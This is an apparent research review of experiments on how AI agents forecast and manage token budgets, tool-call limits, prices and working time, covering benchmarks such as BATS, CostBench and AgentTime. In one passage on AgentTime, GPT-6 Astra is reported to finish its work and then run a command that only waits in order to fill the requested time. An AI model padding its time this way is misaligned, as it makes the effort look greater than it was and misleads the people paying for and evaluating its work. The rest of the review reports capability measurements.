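Across all four environments, stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% (Opus) and 64% (GPT-5.2) of the tokens used on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Both results depend heavily on Warehouse, where the experimenters created the impossible cases by setting targets that the recorded run would miss. Warehouse also produced 545 of the 562 false alarms. On SWE-bench, the closest of the four to ordinary work, there were no false alarms, but the savings varied widely and were measured on only 18 to 40 failed runs per model.

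Saving a given percentage on failed runs saves a smaller percentage of the whole bill, and these figures exclude the cost of asking for the forecasts. If 30% of an agent's runs fail and every run costs the same, saving 40% on the failed runs cuts the bill by 12%. The rule then saves money only if the forecasts cost less than 12% of the original bill.

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) divided total spending, including monitoring, by the number of tasks solved. At regular intervals, a language model read the last three steps of a coding run and estimated the chance of failure. When GPT-5.6 Luna judged its own runs on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, the cost per solved task rose by 8%. Two more expensive GPT models raised it by 39% and 117%. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate judge in the study, but it still raised the cost per solved task by 35% on the SWE-bench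 Verified runs it monitored.

Liang and colleagues trained a group of five small models on the outcomes of past runs, and the group cost far less to consult. On Luna's runs, it lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5% and let 99% of the successful runs continue, but it stopped only 5% of the failing ones. On part of SWE-bench Pro, where runs cost more, it lowered the cost per solved task by 24% but stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. Savings of this size are typical of such monitors. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites one that cut steps by 13 to 26% and another that cut tokens by 15 to 20%.

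An operator could also stop a doubtful run and start again. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed recorded runs under 224 combinations of budget and stopping threshold. In 216 of them, letting the run continue solved more tasks and used fewer tokens than restarting. A restart discards everything the agent has learned about the software and leaves less budget for the new attempt.

### Training a model to forecast

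Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast on an easier, one-box version of Sokoban. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 794 examples with correct answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when its own forecasts were good.

Fine-tuning alone raised the model's accuracy at judging whether the task was still feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. The paper concludes that the model already had this ability and only needed to learn the answer format. Half the test cases were feasible, so random guessing would score 50%. The much lower starting score suggests that many of the model's answers were unusable. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the fine-tuning examples also taught the model something new about the puzzle.

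Ranges were harder to learn. At the start, 10.5% of them contained the true number of tokens. After both stages of training, the best combination reached 47%, with the middle of the range typically off by 28%. Wider ranges are more likely to contain the true number. When the training examples extended 1,000 tokens either side of it, the trained model's ranges contained it about 90% of the time or more, but a range that wide is of little use for a puzzle with a budget of 2,500 tokens.

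The 47% result is for Sokoban. Similar training gave 57% on Search-R1, 79% for dollars in Warehouse and 0% on SWE-bench. Little of the skill carried over between tasks. Models trained on Sokoban and tested on Search-R1, or the reverse, kept only 17 to 36% of their reward. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed completely. The model learned to answer "impossible" every time, which earned a small reward whenever that was true.

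### Why the same task costs different amounts

No forecast can be exact, because costs vary between runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues found differences of up to thirtyfold, while *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports a typical spread of only 1.34 times, based on 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3.

Thirty is the ratio of the most expensive run to the cheapest in the most extreme case among eight models and 500 tasks. The 1.34 is a geometric standard deviation, which describes how much a typical run differs from the average. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of runs fall between the average divided by 1.34 and the average multiplied by 1.34, or between 75 cents and $1.34 for a task that averages $1.

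Converting one measure into the other removes most of the disagreement. With a spread of 1.34, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, and Bai and colleagues typically found a factor of two across four runs. For ten runs, the expected ratio is about 2.5, which matches what *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports for input tokens over ten repeats of a task.

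Ordinary variation of this size would almost never produce a thirtyfold difference. Smékal used five tasks, four of which Kimi K3 solved at least 98% of the time, and ended any run at 120 turns or $4, which left little room for a run to go badly wrong. Bai and colleagues included many tasks that the models failed, and found that the most expensive tasks also varied the most. In the most expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. An operator can allow for ordinary variation by adding a margin to the forecast, but a margin large enough to cover the runaway cases would far exceed what most runs need.

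### Forecasts before the start and during the run

Bai and colleagues asked each agent to estimate its token use before it began a repair. The agent could inspect the software and run the existing tests but could not fix anything, and it saw one worked example of an estimate. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for the tokens that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated, which means the forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation in that use. Without the example, most models stopped following the instructions, and the correlations for the two that still did fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

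Every model's forecasts were too low, especially for input tokens. Unlike BAGEN, this study counts text again each time the model rereads it, so an agent that estimates by proportion would be expected to forecast too low. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the forecast as on the repair itself, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much. Expert judgement was also a weak guide to token use. Of the repairs that experts expected to take over an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average repair rated at under 15 minutes.

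A trial run was much more informative. Smékal used four tasks to learn how cost depends on the wording of the task and on how much the model thinks, then predicted the cost of a fifth. Cutting a full specification down to a short description of the user's need raised the average cost by 30%. Without any run on the fifth task, the typical error was 161%. One run, at an average of 11 cents, reduced it to 36% and raised the correlation between predicted and actual cost from 0.08 to 0.72. Even then, a spending limit had to be 1.9 times the forecast to cover the true cost in 90% of cases, or 95 cents for a forecast of 50 cents.

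The 0.72 correlation is not directly comparable with the 0.39 from 500 tasks. The typical costs of the five tasks ranged from 11 cents to $1.16, so learning which tasks are expensive is enough to produce much of the correlation. A trial is also a full attempt at the task, and on these five it usually succeeded, so it helps someone who will repeat a task or rerun it with more thinking but is of little use for a job that needs doing once.

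Newer models' own forecasts are still overconfident. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,712 runs by six models and asked for ranges that should contain the true cost 90% of the time. On the tasks repeated most, ranges given before the start contained the true cost 53% of the time, and ranges given during the run contained it 77% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's forecasts of its remaining tokens during the run were off by 126,000 on average. Always guessing the median of earlier runs was only slightly worse, at 130,000.

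A small statistical predictor that Ouyang and colleagues trained on past runs was off by only 80,000. The record of the run therefore contained evidence about how much it would use that GPT-5.4 did not take into account. Before a run started, the predictor had little advantage, and Claude Opus 4.6's own forecasts were better (off by 139,000, against 151,000 for the predictor). This differs from the search for early signs of failure, because how much a run will use becomes easier to predict as it proceeds, even where its success does not.

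Some of the missing information may already be inside the model. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) applied a linear formula to a model's internal activations and could estimate how many tokens remained in the answer it was writing. This works for a single answer, but the resources an agent needs for a task also depend on what its tools return, which the model can't know in advance.

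### Forecasting well and spending well

An agent can spend its budget perfectly and still be a mediocre forecaster. The ideal repair agent with 10 units, which makes at most three attempts and keeps 4 units for finishing, uses 6 units in 30% of runs, 8 in 21% and 10 in 49%. It can't know beforehand how many a given run will use. If it forecasts the full range of 6 to 10, its average score under BAGEN's formula is 0.50. A range of 8 to 10 leaves out 30% of runs but scores 0.55, so the formula gives a higher score to an overconfident answer. To spend well, this agent needs to know only its balance, the odds that an attempt will succeed, and how many units an attempt and finishing each use.

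Good judgement also doesn't always affect what an agent spends. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents a broken search tool, the agents nearly always recognised that the results were useless, but most kept searching.

The agents in these probes answered questions about recorded runs or estimated the resources needed for work that had no budget limit. None had to act on a forecast. An agent with a real limit might take a shorter route, skip a check or submit a rougher answer, and so use less than it forecast. To find out whether it does, an experimenter would have to impose the limit while the agent works.

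## Controlled experiments with limits on tool calls and prices

The simplest way to study a limit is to fix the number of tool calls and run the same agent with and without showing it how many calls it has left. Liu and colleagues, at Google and the University of California, Santa Barbara, did this with agents that answer hard questions using the web. The agents could search, which returned titles and short snippets, or browse, which returned the content of a page. Each tool had its own limit, usually 100 calls per question. A run ended when the agent answered or used up either limit.

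### What the display added

Liu and colleagues' Budget Tracker is a status line shown after every tool result. The prompt also contains advice for each level of remaining budget. With at least 70% left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once and open two or three pages. Between 30% and 70%, it should send two or three more precise queries. Between 10% and 30%, it should send a single query to check one fact, and below 10% it should make only essential calls.

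On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent browsing, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6% with a tool-call limit of 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.7% to 10.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 12.2% to 14.0%. Each figure is an average of three runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores have a margin of ±1.2 points, so any single gain could be partly luck. But all three models also improved on two smaller sets of questions, so accuracy was higher with the tracker in all nine comparisons.

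The plain agent's main failure was using too little of its search budget. With 100 searches available, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 and opened 1.4 pages. Even with a limit of 50, it ran out on only 0.8% of the questions. It stopped because it had an answer that seemed good enough or because it was stuck. Gemini 2.5 Flash searched more, making about 30 searches with a limit of 100 and running out on 43% of the questions with a limit of 30. Raising its limit from 30 to 100 increased its accuracy only from 9.0% to 10.0%.

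The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp. The last row is BATS, a fuller system from the same paper.

| Agent | Search limit | Searches made | Correct | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| Plain | 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |
| BATS | 100 | 87.3 | 24.6% | $1.10 | about $4.50 |

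The tracked agent with a limit of 10 was as accurate as the plain agent with a limit of 100 and cost 31% less. The lower limit accounts for all of that saving. When both agents had a limit of 10, the tracked agent cost 31% more than the plain agent, partly because it opened nearly twice as many pages. It also answered more questions correctly, so the two agents' cost per correct answer was almost the same.

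### Planning, checking and trying again

BATS uses the remaining budget to plan the search and check answers. The agent first sorts the clues in the question into broad ones, which can turn up candidates, and narrow ones, which can confirm or rule them out. It keeps a branching checklist of steps and records how many calls each step used. Failed steps stay on the list so the agent doesn't repeat them.

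When the agent proposes an answer, the model checks it against every clue in a separate prompt. The model can accept the answer, continue with the same approach if it looks promising and enough budget remains, or switch to another approach. A short summary then replaces the long record. Even after accepting an answer, BATS starts new attempts until one of the budgets runs out, and a model then picks the best of the accepted answers.

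The paper's component tests break down the improvement from 12.6% to 24.6%. Without planning or checking, BATS scored 14.6%, the same as the tracker alone. Adding both raised the score to 18.7% when the agent stopped at its first accepted answer. The remaining 5.9 points, about half of the total gain, came from using the rest of the budget for further attempts. The searches that the plain agent left unused were therefore useful, but only when the harness kept the agent working.

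Since BATS costs eleven times as much per question as the plain agent, Liu and colleagues also compared it with running the plain agent several times and choosing the answer by vote. On a set of Chinese web questions, BATS with early stopping answered over 37% correctly for about 23 cents per question. Voting cost more than 50 cents per question to reach the same accuracy.

### A newer model with a tighter limit

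Liu and colleagues repeated the test on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a newer model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. With a limit of 50 tool calls per repair, the plain agent solved 36.8% and the tracked agent 55.4%. They made almost the same number of calls, 46.0 and 45.7 on average, and cost about the same.

Here the plain agent's problem was that it ran out of calls. It used an average of 46 of its 50 allowed calls, and raising the limit to 70 lifted its score to 63.0%, so many runs must have ended before the agent had finished the repair. The tracker produced about 70% of that improvement without any extra calls. With a limit of 70, fewer runs were short of calls, and the tracker's advantage shrank to 7 points.

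The display led a search agent with a low limit to use a little more of its budget, and it helped a coding agent get more done with the same number of calls. It doesn't help every model, and some small models overspend even with the balance displayed.

### The number or the advice

The tracker gives the agent a count and advice on how to act on it, and Liu and colleagues did not test the two separately. Some of their results suggest that the advice matters. An agent that uses 14 of its 100 allowed searches never leaves the top band, so it always gets the advice to search widely. A fixed instruction to search widely might have worked as well without a count.

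A test on customer-service conversations supports the same conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 114 retail tasks with a limit of 50 calls each, and used about seven per task with or without the tracker. Its success rate was 63.2% with the tracker and 59.0% without it. Since 86% of the calls went unused, the exact number remaining can hardly have mattered, so the gain probably came from the advice, if it was not chance.

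The number must matter more in the coding test, because an agent can't follow advice about the last 10% of its budget unless it knows when it has reached that point. To settle the question, an experimenter would have to run the same agent with only the number, with only the advice, and with the limit stated once at the start.

### Meters that the agent has to read

In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) tested ten models released that year. Each agent had to query meters to see how much of its budget remained. It received millions of similar items, such as product listings or documents, and had to produce an answer for every one. It had ten hours and 5 million tokens, far too few to put each item to a language model, so it had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a program or a small trained model. The prompt included an instruction to check both meters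 regularly and a warning that the harness would stop the run when either budget ran out, but no advice on how to divide the budget.

Of the 60 runs, 21 hit the token limit, and in eight of those the agent had not delivered the required file of answers. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for four of the eight. The paper's analysis of these runs doesn't count how often agents checked the meters, so it can't distinguish agents that never checked from those that checked and still used too many tokens.

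In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned that it should watch the budget while it did some calculations, but then launched a script to label thousands of items with a separate model call for each. The budget ran out soon afterwards. A budget meter can't prevent overspending when a single action can use up everything before the next reading. The agent would have had to estimate the script's token use beforehand or build a limit into the script.

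Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs with the cutoff disabled, though the prompt still stated the budget. Claude Opus 5's average score for detecting machine-written text rose from 0.71 to 0.93 (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1). GPT-5.6 Sol improved greatly on two tasks but gained only 0.07 on the third. Overspending had therefore spoiled some potentially good runs, but others would have done poorly anyway.

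In the other 39 runs, the agent chose when to stop, sometimes far too early. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened one input file, saw the first 49 lines and mistook them for the whole workload. It submitted 49 answers with about 4.95 million tokens left.

For comparison, a fixed script spent all 5 million tokens on having a cheap model label examples, then trained two small models on the labels. The agent, which could decide how to spend the tokens, scored lower than the better of these two models in 31 of the 60 runs.

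### Rationing the search from outside

In the tree search by Li and colleagues, an ordinary program tracks the budget and chooses the next step, and the language model carries it out. The search favours the most promising lines of inquiry more strongly as the budget runs down. After each tool result, the model scores how much the last step added rather than the whole line, because models tend to overrate their own work. If the step added nothing, the program prompts the model to try a different approach. If it helped, the program continues the line, and once the score is high enough it prompts the model for an answer. The program also reserves a few tokens so that, if the budget is nearly gone and there is still no answer, it can make the model answer from the best line so far.

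Li and colleagues compared tree search with parallel sampling, in which the agent makes several independent attempts and takes a majority vote. They measured the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over four sets of questions. With five tool calls, tree search raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 19.4% to 33.8%. Parallel sampling needed 20 calls to reach 33.4%.

For Qwen3-30B, increasing the budget from 5 to 20 calls raised parallel sampling's score only from 28.9% to 29.3%, because the attempts kept repeating the same mistakes. Tree search scored 38.6% with 5 calls but also levelled off at larger budgets. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability to combine so much evidence.

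They also added the parts of the method one at a time, using GPT-OSS-20B with a limit of ten calls. Parallel sampling scored 26.8%, and a tree search that picked its next line at random scored 21.5%. Scoring the steps raised the tree search to 30.9%, and adding the budget rule raised it to 38.8%. But the rule makes the search greedier as soon as any budget is spent, so a fixed preference for high-scoring lines might have helped as much as tracking the budget.

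*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) built on this tree search and set much tighter limits, from one tool call and 100 output tokens to three calls and 500 tokens. Any run that exceeded either limit counted as a failure. To choose between searching, breaking the question into parts and answering, the program estimates the progress each action would bring, subtracts a penalty that depends on the remaining budget, and divides the result by the action's expected use of resources. The penalty stands in for the price per unit of budget in constrained decision theory. After the search, a second stage can correct small errors in the answer, such as a "yes" that should be "no", without another model call.

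The Qwen3-32B tests covered 16 combinations of question set and budget, with partial credit for overlapping words. The controller had the highest score in seven and tied for first in two. It beat the tree search in 15 and BATS in 10, and its advantage was clearest at the smaller budgets. Results with the larger Qwen3.5-122B were mixed, and BATS or tree search led in several higher-budget tests.

Fang and colleagues call the budget penalty the main source of the improvement, but their component tests support this only weakly. With a limit of two calls and 300 tokens, the full controller averaged 0.52. Without the penalty it averaged 0.38, but removing any one of three other parts also lowered the average to about 0.40, roughly the score of the tree search the controller was built on.

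The controller sometimes scored lower with a larger budget. On Bamboogle, one of the question sets, it scored 0.60 with two calls and 300 tokens but 0.56 with three calls and 500 tokens. Fang and colleagues suggest that larger budgets can lead to redundant searches and less reliable final answers. An ideal agent would never do worse with a larger budget, because it could leave the extra unused. If the drop is not due to chance, the controller used the extra budget badly.

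### Finding the cheapest route

In the search experiments, every call counted equally against the limit. In *CostBench*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead gave each tool its own price and asked agents to complete travel-planning tasks as cheaply as possible. They did not cap spending, so the benchmark tests whether agents can find the cheapest plan, not whether they can keep to a budget.

Each task is a chain of steps, such as identifying the traveller's preferences, searching for options, filtering them and choosing one. The agent can buy a single step at a random price between 15 and 25, or a bundle of consecutive steps. A bundle costs the sum of its steps' individual prices, plus or minus a small random amount. The prices below come from an example in the paper, with letters added to label the tools.

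| Tool | Steps covered | Price | Price per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 22.22 | 22.2 |
| B | 1 and 2 | 40.73 | 20.4 |
| C | 2 and 3 | 38.55 | 19.3 |
| D | 3 and 4 | 42.67 | 21.3 |
| E | 4 | 23.56 | 23.6 |

Tool C has the lowest price per step, but an agent that uses it also has to buy steps 1 and 4 singly, for a total of 22.22 + 38.55 + 23.56 = 84.33. Tools B and D together cost less, at 40.73 + 42.67 = 83.40. To find the cheaper route, the agent has to compare the totals for whole routes instead of picking the lowest price per step at each point. The agent in the example took the route through C and completed the task. It paid 0.93, or about 1%, more than necessary, but its exact-match score was zero because its tool calls differed from the cheapest sequence.

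The number of possible routes grows quickly with the number of steps. The benchmark excludes tools that complete the whole task at once, which leaves 7 ways to divide four steps among tools, 15 for five steps and 127 for eight. GPT-5 found the cheapest route on 95.5% of five-step tasks and 74.8% of eight-step tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 83.7% to 35.2%. Models that wrote out more of the possible routes before choosing generally did better.

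These scores make the overspending look worse than it was. Eight steps cost about 160 in total, and GPT-5 spent an average of 0.31, or 0.2%, more than the cheapest route. In runs without repeated or unnecessary calls, the average excess was only 0.03. Models also found the cheapest route more often when price differences were larger, and the savings they missed were mostly very small.

Agents had more trouble when prices changed partway through a task. On five-step tasks, such changes lowered GPT-5's exact-match score by about 20 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. In the hardest price-change test, GPT-5 found the cheapest route 34.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% on the hardest tasks with stable prices.

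Price changes were difficult partly because the agents had to notice them without being told. The agents were told when a tool became unavailable, and GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores then fell by only about 5 to 10 points, even though losing a tool altered the best route more than a price change did. It would therefore make sense for operators whose prices can change during a run to announce each change to the agent.

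## Controlled experiments with deadlines and working time

A search agent can think at length without using up its tool calls, but thinking does count against a deadline. The running-time benchmark AgentTime has 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, software engineering, office work on a computer and automated research. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used it to measure how well agents can keep to a requested working time, predict how long a task will take, and estimate afterwards how long it took.

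### Working for a requested time

The main experiment compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, in its Claude Code harness, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both in Codex. Each agent attempted every task three times, each time with a different requested working time, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. Across all tasks, the requested times ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. The prompt ended with an instruction to work for the "full" time and do the task as well as possible. The agent could keep working past the requested time, but a hidden cutoff ended any run at twice the task's longest requested time. The official timer ran outside the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent worked, so the agent could not see or alter it, though it could look up the time.

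| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5% of the request | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Ended earlier | 3% | 13% | 55% |
| Ended later | 34% | 48% | 41% |
| Typical miss, as a factor | 1.18 | 1.77 | 2.86 |
| Increase in working time for a request 16 times as long | 12.1 times | 5.0 times | 1.9 times |

A typical miss by a factor of 2.86 means that an agent asked to work for an hour works for about 21 minutes or nearly three hours. The last row compares runs of the same task because requests for more time generally went to harder tasks, which take longer anyway.

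Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on the shortest requests, where the 5% margin leaves little room for error. An agent asked to work for 75 seconds has to finish between 71.25 and 78.75 seconds, and a single step can take longer than that 7.5-second window.

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed. It ran over on 79% of the shortest time requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after about 30% of the requested time. The requested time had much more effect on open-ended work, such as optimising a program. On the five open-ended benchmarks, the fitted trend implies that Fable does about 8.5 times as much work when asked to work 16 times as long, compared with 1.6 times on the other 13.

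Fable also tended to do most of its thinking before it first checked a clock, and then to count time from that reading. When asked to take 75 seconds on one chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same problem with tokens when it launched a script that used up its budget before the next meter reading.

Since Fable and Astra ran in different harnesses, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses on 34 tasks. According to the fitted trends, when asked to work 16 times as long, Fable worked 1.2 times as long in Claude Code and 1.9 times as long in Codex, while Astra worked 8.7 times as long in Claude Code and 12.8 times as long in Codex. Most of the difference between the two therefore comes from the model rather than the harness.

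The share of runs that end on time is less reliable than these trends, because it also depends on how fast the provider runs the model. Astra's share fell from 61% to 27% in Claude Code, but the swapped runs also used a different provider. When the experimenters repeated 20 of Astra's question runs in Codex and changed only the provider, the number that ended on time fell from 12 to 7.

### Filling the time and using it

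An agent can end on time without working the whole time. The experimenters reviewed 158 Astra runs whose transcripts they could classify. In 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command that only waits. All 14 were among the 49 runs on tool-based tasks that Astra ended on time, so this happened in 29% of those runs. In another 74 of the 158 runs, the agent went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. The sample came mostly from three benchmarks, so the rate could differ elsewhere.

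Extra time seldom improved the result. Between a task's shortest and longest requested time, Astra's score stayed the same on 64% of tasks, rose on 23% and fell on 13%. Each agent ran each task only once per requested time, so some of these changes are due to chance. Chance alone should produce about as many rises as falls, so the benefit of extra time is closer to the 10-point difference between them than to the full 23%. Filling the time is also expensive, since Astra's 666 runs cost about $12,000 at list prices, or $18 each.

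For these reasons, an early finish isn't necessarily a fault. A person who tells an agent to "take at most an hour", rather than "work for a full hour", would usually be pleased to have a correct answer after ten minutes. If we count every run that ended early or within 5% of the requested time as meeting an "at most" limit, Astra meets it in 66% of runs, Fable in 59% and Sol in 52%, and the large gap between Astra and Fable narrows to seven points. Neither these figures nor Fable's 4% measure how the agents treat a deadline, since the agents were trying to fill the time and would probably have worked differently under a maximum.

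The extra time does matter on some tasks. On one computer-use task, Fable stopped with a score of 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes, and reached 100% when asked to work for an hour.

### Deadlines that end the task

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* tested negotiations in which agents lost the deal if they ran out of time, whereas an agent in AgentTime usually loses nothing by running a few minutes over. Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate, who had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on terms such as salary, signing bonus and vacation. The prompt explained that each message used up the time it would take to speak at 150 words per minute. Both agents received the time limit at the start, and in half the negotiations they also received the number of seconds left at every turn.

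GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, closed 4% of deals without the display and 32% with it. When the limit was set at five to nine messages rather than in seconds, it closed 98 to 100%. With a limit of five messages, 99% of agents reached a deal. Agents with a time limit and no display averaged 6.7 messages, so most of them had enough exchanges to reach an agreement. Their offers were worth about the same with and without the display, but the odds that the other side would accept an offer of a given value were about six times higher with it.

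In another version of the experiment, every message carried a fixed reminder that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. This reminder produced more deals than the countdown, so the exact number of seconds mattered less than the countdown's results suggest. Liu and colleagues' tracker gave agents both a count and advice without testing them separately, while here a form of advice worked without any count. However, the reminder never changed, so it can't help an agent that needs to use its early time differently from its late time.

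The experimenters later tried repeating the original limit at every turn and telling agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each move. The table shows the share of deals closed. Ranges show the results from two separate batches.

| Model | Limit given once | Original limit repeated | Agent keeps its own count | Remaining time shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40–43% | 47% | 56% | 68–70% |
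| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 7% | 36% | 23–24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16–19% | 16% | 14% | 28–35% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better with its own count than with the display, so it could keep track of time but didn't until the prompt told it to. The speaking rule let an agent work out most of the elapsed time from the number of words in the transcript, but agents doing ordinary work seldom have such a rule.

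Showing the remaining time produced a statistically clear gain in only five of ten model configurations. Several of the others closed almost no deals under any condition, so their results reflect poor negotiating more than a poor sense of time. In a second bargaining scenario, GPT-5.1-chat-latest never closed more than 5% of deals.

Reasoning can use up the available time. Qwen3-8B closed 31% of deals with its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, the model wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning before each message, which left time for only a few messages, and it closed at most 3% of deals. *Late but Valuable* (2026) cites a similar result from Gaia2, a benchmark with a simulated clock, in which higher reasoning effort lowered performance on time-sensitive tasks.

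Agents can also miss deadlines they have explicitly planned for. In the simulated home in *Words to World* (2026), conditions keep changing while the agent observes and reasons. Agents running in Codex and Claude Code often scheduled the right kind of action for later, but the devices were not in the required state at the next check, or the room had not reached the target range by the deadline. An agent has to start early enough for the action to take effect and then check that it did.

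### Noticing that information is old

Time matters even without a deadline, because the information an agent has looked up goes out of date. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* tested this with conversations from 76 scenarios, from stock markets to published regulations. Each conversation ended with a question the agent could answer from an earlier result or by calling a tool again. Human raters judged which option was better given how much time had passed, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

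The score is the average of the agent's success rates on cases that needed a new lookup and cases that didn't, so guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Timestamps made most models call tools more often, even when people considered another call unnecessary.

The models improved little even when the prompt stated the elapsed time, so difficulty subtracting timestamps doesn't explain their poor results. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, perhaps because they treated the number of turns as a sign of how much time had passed. Six Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. A general reminder that time had passed had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little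 for most other models.

### Estimating running time

Agents can estimate how long a finished run took more easily than they can manage their time during it, provided that the record contains clues about time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long it had taken on 23 finished tasks. With the record intact, Sol's estimates were typically off by 7%. After the researchers removed timestamps and other clues, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's by a factor of about 2.6. Ordinary transcripts contain many such clues, including the durations in test reports and the modification times in file listings.

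That comparison overstates the importance of timestamps because the stripped version also left out the model's encrypted reasoning, and the amount of reasoning is a clue to how long a run took. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from science questions, which involve a lot of reasoning and little else. Without those questions, the three agents' estimates were off by factors of only 1.4 to 2.0. Transcript length alone is very informative. In an earlier study of 200 runs in each harness, the number of visible events tracked running time slightly better than the agents' own reports did.

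Models are much worse at judging how long they took on short tasks that give them no clues about time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four models on 68 tasks that took between 1 and 90 seconds. After finishing, GPT-4o reported an average of 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. It underestimated the time on six longer tasks with tools, reporting 30 seconds for runs of ten minutes.

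Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer, using 26 pairs designed to be difficult. The models were right 46 to 58% of the time. In 11 of the pairs, the task that seemed harder was quicker, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only two. It seems to have used apparent difficulty to estimate duration, although 11 pairs is a small sample. Some of the other pairs were nearly impossible to order, such as two tasks that took 5.63 and 5.69 seconds.

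Before starting a task, the stronger models mostly overestimated how long it would take. GPT-5's typical forecast was 6.1 times the true duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times, but two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, typically underestimated. In AgentTime, 83% of Sol's forecasts were too high, compared with 66% of Astra's and 63% of Fable's. On average, Sol's forecasts were about three times the true duration, Astra's 1.4 times and Fable's 1.3 times. Individual forecasts varied far more than these averages suggest. Astra's were typically too high or too low by a factor of 2.9, even though it followed requested times closely. An agent can follow a requested time by checking a clock, but to forecast a duration it must estimate work it hasn't done yet.

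A model that predicts about the same time for most tasks can also seem to forecast accurately by chance. In an early experiment on rebuilding programs from their compiled versions, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted roughly an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus looked well calibrated because it took 85 minutes on average, but GPT-5.5 averaged 17.5 minutes, so its similar guess was about four times too high.

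### Why time forecasts run high and token forecasts run low

Time is harder to estimate than tokens because the model receives only text, and the same text can take very different amounts of time to produce. Garikaparthi gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through an online service or 20 on a home computer. The prompt does not include this information. Tools add further variation. In the program-rebuilding experiment, more than 80% of the time went on thinking and generating text, according to *your agents are not time aware*, an earlier post on the AgentTime work. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a 14.6-hour overnight run of coding agents and found that the model was working for only 26% of it. Even with an exact token count, an agent would need to convert tokens to time differently in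 each case.

This also explains how the same agent could forecast too much time and too few tokens, the error that Lin and colleagues and Bai and colleagues found. Apart from time spent on tools, running time is the number of tokens divided by the generation speed. Suppose a model forecasts 10,000 tokens at 10 tokens per second, or 1,000 seconds. It actually generates 20,000 tokens at 80 per second, about the speed that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured for Fable, and finishes in 250 seconds. Its token forecast was half the actual number, and its time forecast was four times the actual time.

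According to the earlier post, agents tend to underestimate how fast they generate text. The bias may also come from the durations in training data, most of which describe people at work. Fable 5 forecast about four times as long for a skilled professional as for itself, and Sol about three times as long, so the models don't simply repeat human figures. But they may start from a human duration and reduce it too little.

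The forecasts don't seem to be too high just because agents gave up sooner than they expected. Among runs that scored at least 95%, Fable 5's forecasts were still 3.1 times too high and Sol's 9.9 times. The harness doesn't seem to be responsible either, because the models gave similar forecasts in Claude Code and Codex.

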